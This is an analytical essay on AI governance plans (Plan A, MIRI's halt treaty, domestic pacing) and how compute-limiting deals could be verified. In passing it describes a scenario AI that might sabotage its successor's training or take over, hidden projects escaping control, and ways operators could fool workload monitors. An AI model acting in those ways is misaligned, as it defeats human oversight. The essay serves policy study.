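Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The case against racing is that one year leaves too little time for safety work. Lifland estimates that researchers would have 100 billion H100-equivalent-years of computing for safety under Plan A, compared with 500,000 under Plan D, which is a race. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) As of October 2026, his median estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI was 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D. He has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better.

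Even if more time is safer, the main argument against stopping altogether is that deals break down. Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but lapsed in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden some of its chips could also make progress in secret. Alexander puts the hidden share at about 1.5%, slightly above the scenario's own figure, and reports the group's estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to train dangerous AI, and then no government could be sure that others were complying.

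These estimates are rough, but together they suggest that a deal has a decade or two to achieve something permanent. Plan A takes 11 years. Alexander adds that nuclear war and engineered pandemics would remain threats during any delay, and that AI might help prevent them. The authors also want the benefits of AI sooner, and Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

### MIRI's agreement to halt

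The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, started from a different end state in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress before AI can automate AI research. The halt would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

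The agreement restricts training runs according to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, they use. It bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The limit is strict enough that no company could again train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could still use existing AI.

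A fixed limit on computing weakens over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount. The agreement therefore also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Plan A instead proposes that companies publish their discoveries so that governments can decide which ones to forbid, while MIRI wants to prevent the dangerous discoveries from being made.

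Both proposals have stages, but they cover different periods. MIRI's stages lead from the present to the full agreement and the halt. After that, the only condition is that the world must solve the critical problems of alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. Most of Plan A's stages come after its deal and lead through steadily more powerful AI. Under MIRI's plan, no one has to judge whether each new level of AI is safe, but the plan gives up the expert-level AI researchers that Plan A relies on, so humans would have to do most of the alignment research.

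Whether that trade is sensible depends mainly on whether people can contain expert-level AI and get honest work out of it. If they can, Plan A gets far more alignment research done before its deal is likely to fail. Otherwise, it brings the world to a dangerous level of AI by 2035 with the consent of every major government. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including the regulators who would have to approve each step, knows how to align advanced AI. But their halt has to last as long as the research takes, and the treaties that worry Alexander are a poor precedent for an agreement that lasts decades.

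The United States and China hold most of the power in both designs. MIRI's agreement has an Executive Council, with these two countries as its first members, and a technical body to coordinate restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Two members can't outvote each other, so the council could still deadlock. But a deadlock would matter less than in the Consortium, because the council mostly has to leave a limit in place, while the Consortium has to agree repeatedly on how far to raise its ceiling and which new techniques to ban.

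MIRI acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that companies and financial markets would bear heavy costs, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the controls would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Beginning at home

In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project reconsidered whether the international deal has to come first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States could regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules to other countries. The United States could start almost immediately, without waiting for China. The proposals took less than a week's work, and the group calls them tentative.

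The stages run from easiest to most difficult. The government could start with a temporary pause on making the best models more capable, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing ones. It could then set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety work that companies publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Hamamoto reports that the leading companies now use about half their computing power for AI research and development, according to estimates that Kokotajlo cited to the Senate in September.

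As an alternative to minimum shares, companies could automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop and delay when an AI could sabotage the training of its successor.

The last and hardest option is a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues give the example of less than 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That figure is far too high for a long plan. Companies operating at the limit would create a total risk of about 11% over one year and 45% over the five years Plan A spends scaling. The group considers a risk limit the ideal form of regulation if governments implement it well, but admits that risk judgements are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them.

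Researchers disagree about how long the United States could sustain a pause alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. In response to this kind of worry, Lifland and colleagues argue that American restrictions would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal better algorithms only if American companies developed them. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, a domestic pause could last well beyond six months, but if Chinese companies can advance on their own, the United States would need a deal with China almost as soon as the pause began.

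## Checking a plan for hidden assumptions

A staged plan can look complete and still depend on something nobody has noticed, such as equipment that doesn't exist or a government that acts against its own interests. One way to find such dependencies is scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a plausible story in which the plan succeeds.

### How the test works

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method. The planner starts with a concrete story of how events would probably go, adds the policy, and continues the story. At each step the planner asks what happens next, and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what everyone else is doing. If some actor hasn't, the planner must either let it act or explain why it doesn't.

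Suppose a new law bans very large training runs in the United States. The companies still want better models, so they look for data centres abroad, and a Gulf state with cheap power would gain by hosting them. The planner has to decide whether Washington would block chip exports to that state, whether the state could buy chips elsewhere, and so on until nobody has an obvious move left. The ban therefore also needs a policy on chip exports.

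Once the story is coherent, the planner tests it by asking what would happen if aligning AI were much harder than expected, if a company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI took so long to arrive that China could build its own chip supply chain. Role-play exercises also produce realistic reactions, because each player is looking after one side's interests.

Even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. Scrutinizing it is meant to expose the weak points of a single plan, a narrower purpose than at Shell, where a set of stories prepared managers for different futures.

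### Six kinds of weakness

The AI Futures Project lists six kinds of weakness that the test can expose. Some proposals only appeal to values that nobody opposes, such as a call for the democratic, multinational development of human-level AI. To write the story, the proposer would have to say which countries take part, how they vote and who controls the data centres, and may find that they approve of democracy but have no specific plan.

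Other proposals rely on bad analogies. Retraining seems the natural response to AI because workers displaced by past waves of automation moved into new jobs. A planner who imagines AI doing all office work has to say where the office workers would go and, if they would become electricians, how long automated researchers would take to build robots that can wire a house. Still, the project concludes too quickly that retraining is a bad proposal. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predicted that retraining would add about 2.76 million people to the US labour force if AI progress were rapid. That would be a worthwhile gain unless machines did nearly everything, in which case it would help little.

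Many strategists also don't consider what would happen after their plan succeeded. A common goal is to beat China to human-level AI, and the writer Gwern asks what the winner would do next. If China responded with a crash programme that would catch up in a year, the United States could sabotage the programme, bomb it, offer China a licence, or enjoy faster growth until the lead was gone. The benefit of winning depends on which of these the United States would choose, so a plan to win the race is incomplete without that choice.

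Optimistic assumptions often involve an actor that ignores its own incentives for no stated reason. For example, someone proposing a treaty may forget that the signatories would be racing without it and are probably looking for ways to break out. One part of a plan may also rule out another, as happened in the project's own draft. Finally, a policy may do some good without addressing the main problem.

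### Testing a liability law

The project uses a liability law in the world of *AI 2027* as its example of missing the main problem. Congress makes AI companies strictly liable in 2026, so they must pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. A year later OpenBrain, the leading American company in the story, is using an AI called Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. OpenBrain's Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind, which at OpenBrain's speed equals more than eight years of ordinary research.

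OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose the lead. The law may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it hardly affects this choice. Agent-4 works inside the company and hasn't yet injured anyone who could sue. If it takes over, no court will be left to award damages, and even in a lesser disaster a company can't pay more than it owns.

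A supporter of the law could reject the story and argue that if the main danger is criminals using AI to attack hospitals or make weapons, courts will still exist afterwards, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to add safeguards. The AI Futures Project does not dispute this reply. The two sides can then debate which future is more likely, and that is more useful than debating liability in the abstract.

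The supporter could also say that liability is one part of a larger package and was never meant to stop a race on its own. The project accepts this too, since its test is most useful for grand plans. For a modest policy, the project suggests adding it to the default story and seeing whether the ending changes. If it doesn't, the planner looks for a story in which the policy would matter, then asks how likely that story is and how much the default had to change to produce it.

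For example, insurers might refuse to cover OpenBrain until outside auditors had examined its AI systems. For that to affect Agent-4, the insurers would have to know it existed, their terms would have to cover AI used only inside the company, and OpenBrain would have to fear losing its insurance more than losing to DeepCent. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the law has a one-in-eight chance of changing OpenBrain's decision. That could justify passing a law that imposes little burden, but the chance is too low to rely on for preventing a catastrophe.

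### The equipment missing from Plan A

The method also changed Plan A while the AI Futures Project was writing it. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. But a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and much of that technology didn't exist. So the group added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme that sped up Covid vaccines in 2020.

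A story with dates makes it hard to miss that work on the equipment has to start years before the pause. A list of recommendations could include both without anyone noticing this. Alexander estimates that work has to start in 2027 or 2028 for the equipment to be ready for a deal in 2029. That is before the president who wants the deal takes office, so the crash programme needs support from people who haven't adopted the plan. The project says this discovery changed its current policy priorities.

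Finding a missing step doesn't mean anyone will take it. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core verification work is behind schedule or hasn't begun.

### More than one wise president

Political critics object most to the scenario's assumptions. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes" the government does what his group recommends. Friedman argues that a policy can't be stress-tested by assuming the political transformation it depends on. In Semafor, the journalist Reed Albergotti compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed.

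The AI Futures Project replies that it recommends Plan A but doesn't predict its adoption. That is a fair defence of assuming the president's first decision, since a doctor can predict what a drug will do without predicting that the patient will take it. But the plan needs many more good decisions after the first. A president elected in 2028 must leave office by January 2037, and the plan runs until 2040, so at least one successor has to keep to it, as do the members of Congress elected in 2030 and every two years after that.

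Friedman lists others who could obstruct the plan. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, courts hear their property claims, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. Scenario scrutiny is supposed to follow the incentives of such actors, but the writer can skip them under the rule that America chooses well.

Even if both presidents wanted a deal, they might not agree on terms. Friedman argues that China would want access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman also thinks the scenario gives each government the other's strengths, with Washington suddenly directing industry as Beijing does and Beijing opening itself to auditors as Washington might.

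In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi doesn't endorse the plan but thinks such objections underestimate how quickly politics can change. Peace treaties often involve concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed, and in January 2020 few people foresaw lockdowns or trillions of dollars in cash payments. Covid shows that governments will take drastic measures in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that they would keep to Plan A for 11 years, since most Covid measures ended within about three.

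According to Friedman, the project itself estimates a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. The authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening at all, which implies a roughly 2% to 8% chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it largely intact for a decade.

The AI Futures Project has conceded part of the criticism. It says it has less expertise in American domestic governance than in other parts of the plan, and has asked for better proposals. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen in the plan before the deal with China. He said domestic rules might be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. The group's August proposals follow the same reasoning and would regulate American companies first.

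### Why nobody nationalises the companies

In the scenario, both presidential candidates in 2028 try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post asked why the government doesn't simply take over the AI companies. The companies are unpopular, and a takeover is easy to explain to voters. The commenter thinks the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over private industry, would authorize this. The commenter also doubts that a government would leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed the technology was close and dangerous.

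Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made nearly the opposite complaint, that Plan A already amounts to "de facto" nationalisation. The group's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, says the companies stay private and that publishing their research would make it harder for the government to bully them. It adds that the president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, or use export controls to block its models.

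This reply makes the reader's question harder to answer. If the president can take over a company at will and would win votes by doing so, the writer has to explain why it doesn't happen. A commenter on the reply suggested that a takeover would use up a lot of political capital and might fail in court.

Nationalisation would matter most at the start of the deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that if every leading AI company is in one country, its government could take control of them all. In 2029 the deal has not yet spread advanced AI to other countries, so nearly all the leading companies are still American. A takeover might help the negotiations, since the US government could make promises on behalf of companies it controlled. It might also convince the Chinese government that the United States was preparing to use AI as a weapon. These possibilities lead to very different scenarios, and Plan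 A covers neither.

### The growth figures

In *Superintelligence soon*, the economics writer Pethokoukis (2026) starts from a courtroom rule that jurors may disregard everything a witness says if the witness lies about one material fact. Pethokoukis suggests that readers may likewise disregard a whole scenario if a key premise is plainly absurd, and finds the economic argument of *AI 2040* weak even for readers who accept its technological argument.

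The scenario at its launch had growth of 50% in 2032 and world GDP rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. Paying every American about $1 million in 2035 would cost around $340 trillion, more than ten times current annual US GDP.

Many economists expect something far smaller. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is just 4% higher by 2040. They attribute this to weak links, the steps in production that delay all the others. If a house takes ten months to build and design takes two of them, an AI that designs houses instantly still leaves eight months of work.

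Kokotajlo answers that robots will do that work too. Once machines can do almost any job and build more machines, the workforce can double every year instead of growing only as fast as people reproduce. Kokotajlo expects governments to limit growth to roughly one doubling a year. Krier objects that the model moves much too fast from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal and part of how organisations work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that critics also dispute how much automating research would speed it up.

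Pethokoukis's rule is too harsh for scenarios. A witness's lie is a reason to doubt the rest of their testimony, but a mistaken premise in a scenario undermines only the conclusions that depend on it. Zvi also thinks the growth forecasts are too optimistic, but argues that the recommendations hold without them. That is mostly right, because the danger of a race depends on what AI can do inside a data centre, even if it changes the building trade slowly.

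But Plan A also relies on growth to keep governments in the deal. If AI reached the level of top experts while the economy grew by only 5% a year, the danger would remain, but the rewards for staying in the deal would be much smaller.

### Officials who explain evidence away

Inspections produce evidence, but officials still have to decide whether a gap in the chip count reflects a clerical error or a hidden data centre, and whether a safety case is sound. In many of the failures the plan itself describes, the monitoring works but people misjudge the results. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and officials underestimate the risks in safety cases they want to approve. In one version, a leader pushes ahead and challenges other countries to object.

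The group's reply to Krier proposes transparency as a safeguard. Anyone could inspect the evidence behind a decision to ban a training method and check the regulators' work. That would make mistakes easier to notice, but the people in charge might still not correct them.

In an example Kokotajlo gave Lawfare, Japanese commanders used war games to test their plan for the 1942 Battle of Midway. In one game, the player commanding the American side placed a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The commanders dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they won the battle in much the same way.

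Penalties for breaking the deal can deter a government that knows it is cheating, but they wouldn't prevent this kind of error, in which a government persuades itself that an ambiguous result is harmless. The AI Futures Project expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars' worth of economic pressure on governments, which would give officials a strong motive to do this. The project has asked for proposals for a regulator that companies couldn't capture.

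### Leaders who don't follow their interests

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post on scenario scrutiny raised another objection, to the method itself. The reader argued that the equilibrium question is useless when applied to leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim more than any national interest. If Xi Jinping insulted Trump on national television over AI, the reader suggested, American policy would change enormously even though neither country's interests had changed.

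The project's post accepts that actors may fail to serve their own interests because they are ignorant, can't coordinate or haven't considered every option, but it says the writer should state the reason. Pride can be a stated reason too, but the writer should decide how proud a president is before writing the scene. Otherwise, the writer can use a fit of temper to justify any ending.

Planners can also ask what would happen after one humiliating remark during the presidents' 2031 dispute over a training technique. If it would end the deal, the plan is too fragile, regardless of the two countries' interests.

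Politicians may also have other goals. The reader who asked about nationalisation doubts that most candidates would connect AI with China, because they see the two as separate issues. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan while it was being written, thinks talking about a race with China reinforces a harmful idea. Kokotajlo said that Ngo may be right, but that the group wanted to start from how people in Washington already think.

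### A minimum requirement

The AI Futures Project treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement for a policy. Similarly, a construction firm has to submit a blueprint and a cost estimate with its bid, but submitting them isn't enough to win the contract. One success story shows that a policy could work in one future, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would do in others. Writing a success story can also make people too confident that events will follow it.

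Krier argues that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome, and that the detail makes it look more coherent than it is. The group replied that designing one is very difficult, because ideas it liked kept turning out to conflict with other parts of the plan. Both can be right, because requiring consistency rules out many scenarios, but a consistent scenario can still rest on a false premise.

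Ngo complained that readers can't easily tell which parts of Plan A are goals and which are there for realism. The group says it wishes it had done better at this, and it wrote a supplement on the plan's assumptions partly to help.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher quoted by Zvi, first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is and that Plan A was the best plan available. A fair test of that judgement would need rival plans in similar detail, and the AI Futures Project says nobody has published one. It would like to see scenarios for an indefinite halt, for arms-control-style limits on each country's chips, and for a single international project to develop AI. Without such scenarios, critics have to guess at the flaws of Plan A's rivals. Krier would not want governments to adopt any plan this detailed,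 because their strategies usually leave room to change course.

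## The premise that a deal can be verified

Nearly every cooperative plan assumes that rival governments can check each other's AI work without trusting each other. Under Plan A, research can't restart until they can do this, and MIRI's halt might need such checks for decades. Without them, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Both may prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but neither dares slow down while the other might be racing in secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in a University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), that good verification lets governments make deals they would otherwise have to refuse. For example, new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

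Most schemes for verifying an AI deal rely on monitoring chips. Training an advanced AI takes algorithms, data and computing power, and only the computing power depends on objects that an inspector can count. Governments would have to find the chips that already exist, control where new ones go, check what declared data centres do with theirs, and limit what could stay hidden. Even perfect monitoring of the declared sites would be of little use if a tenth of the world's chips were elsewhere. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) makes the same point about rules for American companies, which could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring.

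### Finding the chips that already exist

Plan A's first year starts with the published lists of purchases and sales. If a manufacturer declares 50,000 chips sold to a distributor and the distributor's customers declare only 45,000, someone has to trace the other 5,000. Inspectors then check that the chips are at the listed locations. The 1.5% hidden share in *Introducing Plan A* is an estimate of what these checks would miss.

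Large data centres are the easiest sites to check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public sources to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. But they relied on Huawei's own documents to learn what kind of servers the campus uses, and a government with something to hide could falsify such documents.

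Smaller batches of chips are harder to track. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026), of the research nonprofit C4ADS, used trade, company and Chinese government records and found that restricted Nvidia chips still arrive. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The trade therefore appears in records, but years of enforcement haven't stopped it.

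Tracing should work best for chips that cross a border, because more than one country has records of the sale. If a Chinese company buys a chip that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made, all the records are in China, so American analysts would depend on inspections and spies.

A country can also use chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power China can access through foreign cloud services at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A count of the chips inside China would miss all of it, which is a practical reason for Plan A to bring other countries into the deal.

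### Controlling new chips

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. Nvidia and Huawei are among the few designers, and the main factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing order these companies to ship only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to check. Both new and existing chips go to "whitesites", the group's term for licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

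American export controls already do part of this job. A deal would add mutual access, with American auditors inside SMIC and Chinese auditors following shipments from TSMC. This access would require political agreement more than new technology.

If new chips were controlled, a hidden stock would also shrink as its chips failed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that hid its chips in 2029 would have few working ones left by 2035, unless it could smuggle in replacements or used the chips sparingly.

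It would be hard to evade a deal by training a dangerous AI on ordinary computers instead of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. The Chinese government might conceivably enlist that many devices, but it couldn't do so in secret.

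Instead of using phones, a covert project could spread AI chips over dozens of unremarkable buildings. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that companies will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as enormous ones.

### Telling old models from new training

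An inspector in a data centre can count the machines but can't see whether they are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Plan A's opening pause allows the first and forbids the second, so it needs equipment that can tell them apart. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as a way to establish that monitored chips only run permitted models. (Inference is the use of a model that has already finished training.)

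One useful difference between training a model and running it is the amount of data that moves between machines. In ordinary training, racks of chips constantly send one another corrections to the model. A full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte. If a device limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending that set would take about 28 hours. The text of prompts and answers is tiny by comparison, so a chatbot could work normally under the same limit. Video would be harder to accommodate, and some training methods exchange corrections only rarely, so a limit on traffic isn't enough on its own.

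The next layer of checking is to record the traffic and rerun some of the calculations behind it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design on MIRI's website, puts taps on the network cables. The operator immediately hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of each message but keeps the message. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random and demand the matching messages. The operator can't substitute a different message, because its fingerprint wouldn't match. A computer in a sealed environment then repeats the calculation to check whether the permitted model produced that answer.

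Inspectors can verify a deal without rerunning much of a data centre's work. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from forbidden work and the inspectors test 10,000 messages at random. The chance that they miss every forbidden one is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. The chance is about the same whether the data centre sends a million messages a day or a trillion.

The two countries also don't need a chip that both trust, which might be impossible to make. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the inspectors rely on the sealed environment to report accurately, and the operator relies on it not to leak anything else. Redundant computers that check one another give both sides this assurance. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones that people can physically inspect.

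All this still leaves work that stays inside a rack and never appears in the traffic. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three measures, any one of which might substantially slow training with today's algorithms. Inspectors could require proof of how the chips use more than 95% of their computing capacity, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that a half-trained model can't accumulate, or rerun enough output to cut the room for hidden messages below 0.01%. Its author knew of no prototype that reached any of these thresholds.

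Physical sensors can check compliance without the operator's cooperation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a measuring coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran models or trained them. Software that had seen only permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows with forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Continuous monitoring also caught all 188 of the operator's attempts to slip training between declared jobs, typically within three seconds.

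The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is excellent for one chip, but 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour at that rate, so inspectors would have to combine the signals somehow. More seriously, an operator who secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning what is normal can make it treat training as normal, so someone has to watch the first recording closely.

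Even good inference-only checks would cover only the first stage of Plan A. Companies resume training in 2030, and inspectors must then establish that each run follows the rules. Lui calls this training verification and considers it harder than checking that a data centre only runs inference. The AI Futures Project proposes developing inference-only checks first, which is reasonable for a pause, but Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. A permitted model can also generate practice data for a hidden one, so a data centre could help a covert project without training anything itself.

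### How ready the equipment is

The parts of the scheme are at very different stages of readiness.

| Part of the scheme | What exists in 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and tracing | Sales records, trade data, satellite images | A duty to declare, and access to both countries' records |
| Control of new chips | A handful of factories, and US export controls | Mutual audits of factories and shipments |
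| Inference-only checks | Designs and small laboratory tests | Equipment that works in large data centres against a hostile government |
| Training checks | Early designs | An agreed way to show that a run obeys the rules |
| Monitored sites | Secure data centres | Foreign inspectors and equipment that both sides accept |

Alexander, who estimated that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years, has recommended grants to organisations building it, so he knows the work but also has reason to be hopeful. Harack and colleagues were more cautious, judging in 2025 that rules about computing in data centres could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. If serious work started in 2027 or 2028, as Plan A's schedule requires, the equipment would be ready between 2028 and 2030 by Alexander's estimate, and in 2032 or 2033, well after the restart, by Harack and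 colleagues' estimate.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much each scheme keeps secret. Harack and colleagues want inspections to be compatible with military and intelligence uses of AI, so their scheme needs special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential calculations. Under Plan A's publication rule, the methods are already public, so inspectors can worry much less about revealing them. Customers' data and military uses would still need protection.

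Work since then has moved quickly. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* to compare approaches, including power sensors and rerun calculations. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommended that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. But *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-specialist, concluded on 1 December that the tools still aren't ready. A pause that began today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let governments switch the data centres back on.

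AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't have to wait for any of this. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. It would be hard to hide a large project from inspectors who can read the company's messages. The inspections could start quickly and would check training as well as inference. However, they would cover only the laboratories that governments know about, and they would show each country almost everything the other's companies know.

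Governments have failed to agree on inspections that needed far fewer inspectors than Plan A would. *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. Both numbers reflected political decisions about how much doubt to accept, rather than scientific calculations. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. Under Plan A, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept about hidden chips.

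Misreporting at known sites may be as serious a problem as hidden ones. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that American companies log every job their chips run, so that auditors can see what share of computing power goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They admit that their basic method wouldn't withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, a company that declared 20% might really be using 26%. The same error across the whole industry would be several times larger than the hidden stock that Plan A warns about.

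### What a covert project could get

The AI Futures Project estimates how much AI computing power China could hide if it competently diverted chips starting a year before the deal and the US government competently carried out Plan A's policies. The group gives an 80% chance that China would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. At launch, the median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without accounting for the chance that someone later discovers the covert project.

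The top of that range exceeds the plan's limit of about 1% for restarting research. If Chinese officials hid chips that well, American inspectors might refuse to restart, or restart in the mistaken belief that the limit had been met. Alexander's figure of 1.5% is close to the group's bad case, not its middle one.

The date of the deal also matters because it affects how capable a hidden project's AI is at the start. A project that goes into hiding in 2029 starts with AI that still needs human researchers. If the deal came after the automated coder, a project with the same number of chips would start with AI that could do much of the research itself.

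The hidden share shrinks as the rest of the world builds more chips. If 1.5 million H100-equivalents were 0.5% of the world's total when the deal began, the total would be 300 million. The scenario later has a world total of 60 billion, of which 1.5 million is only 0.0025%. This is why Plan A adds computing power but holds back algorithms, which a covert project can copy once they are published.

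But the 1.5 million chips haven't become any slower. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so at 40% efficiency 1.5 million of them would do 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Together, they would take 28 minutes to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which MIRI's agreement bans a training run. Better algorithms would let the same chips do more each year. If the project doubled its algorithmic efficiency annually, then after ten years it could do what would have taken about 1.5 billion H100-equivalents at the start, even though its share of the world's chips had fallen two-hundredfold.

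Whether the share or the absolute amount of computing power matters more depends on the threat. If a hidden AI has to win a war or dominate an economy, an opponent with 40,000 times as much has an enormous advantage. If it only has to design a pandemic or escape its makers' control, the opponent's advantage may not help much.

Keeping 1.5 million chips secret for years would be difficult. At 700 watts each, that many H100s would draw more than a gigawatt, over three times the power of Huawei's campus at Horinger. Newer chips use less power for the same work, and the project could be spread across several sites, but it would still need electricity, cooling and staff, all of which inspectors and spies could look for.

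Another reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post proposed destroying the factories and many of the chips instead, arguing that machines are easier to police than ideas. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make covert projects more dangerous. In Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips wouldn't give a country much of an advantage, but they might if everyone else had given up theirs. The reader answered that a hidden AI could do less harm without huge data centres and armies of robots to take over, and that spies would probably find the project. Neither side has shown which effect is larger.

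### If a much better algorithm appears

All these estimates assume that dangerous AI takes a lot of computing power. A commenter on the launch post argued that researchers will probably discover, and publish, an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. If a discovery cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 1,000, the hidden 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do what takes 1.5 billion today. A university with 1,000 chips could do what now takes a million, and no inspection scheme could find every cluster that small.

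The commenter wanted governments to restrict research itself, much as the United States once restricted what experts could publish about military radar. Only people with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, and Chinese officials would sit in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The proposal is nearly the reverse of Plan A, which requires companies to publish.

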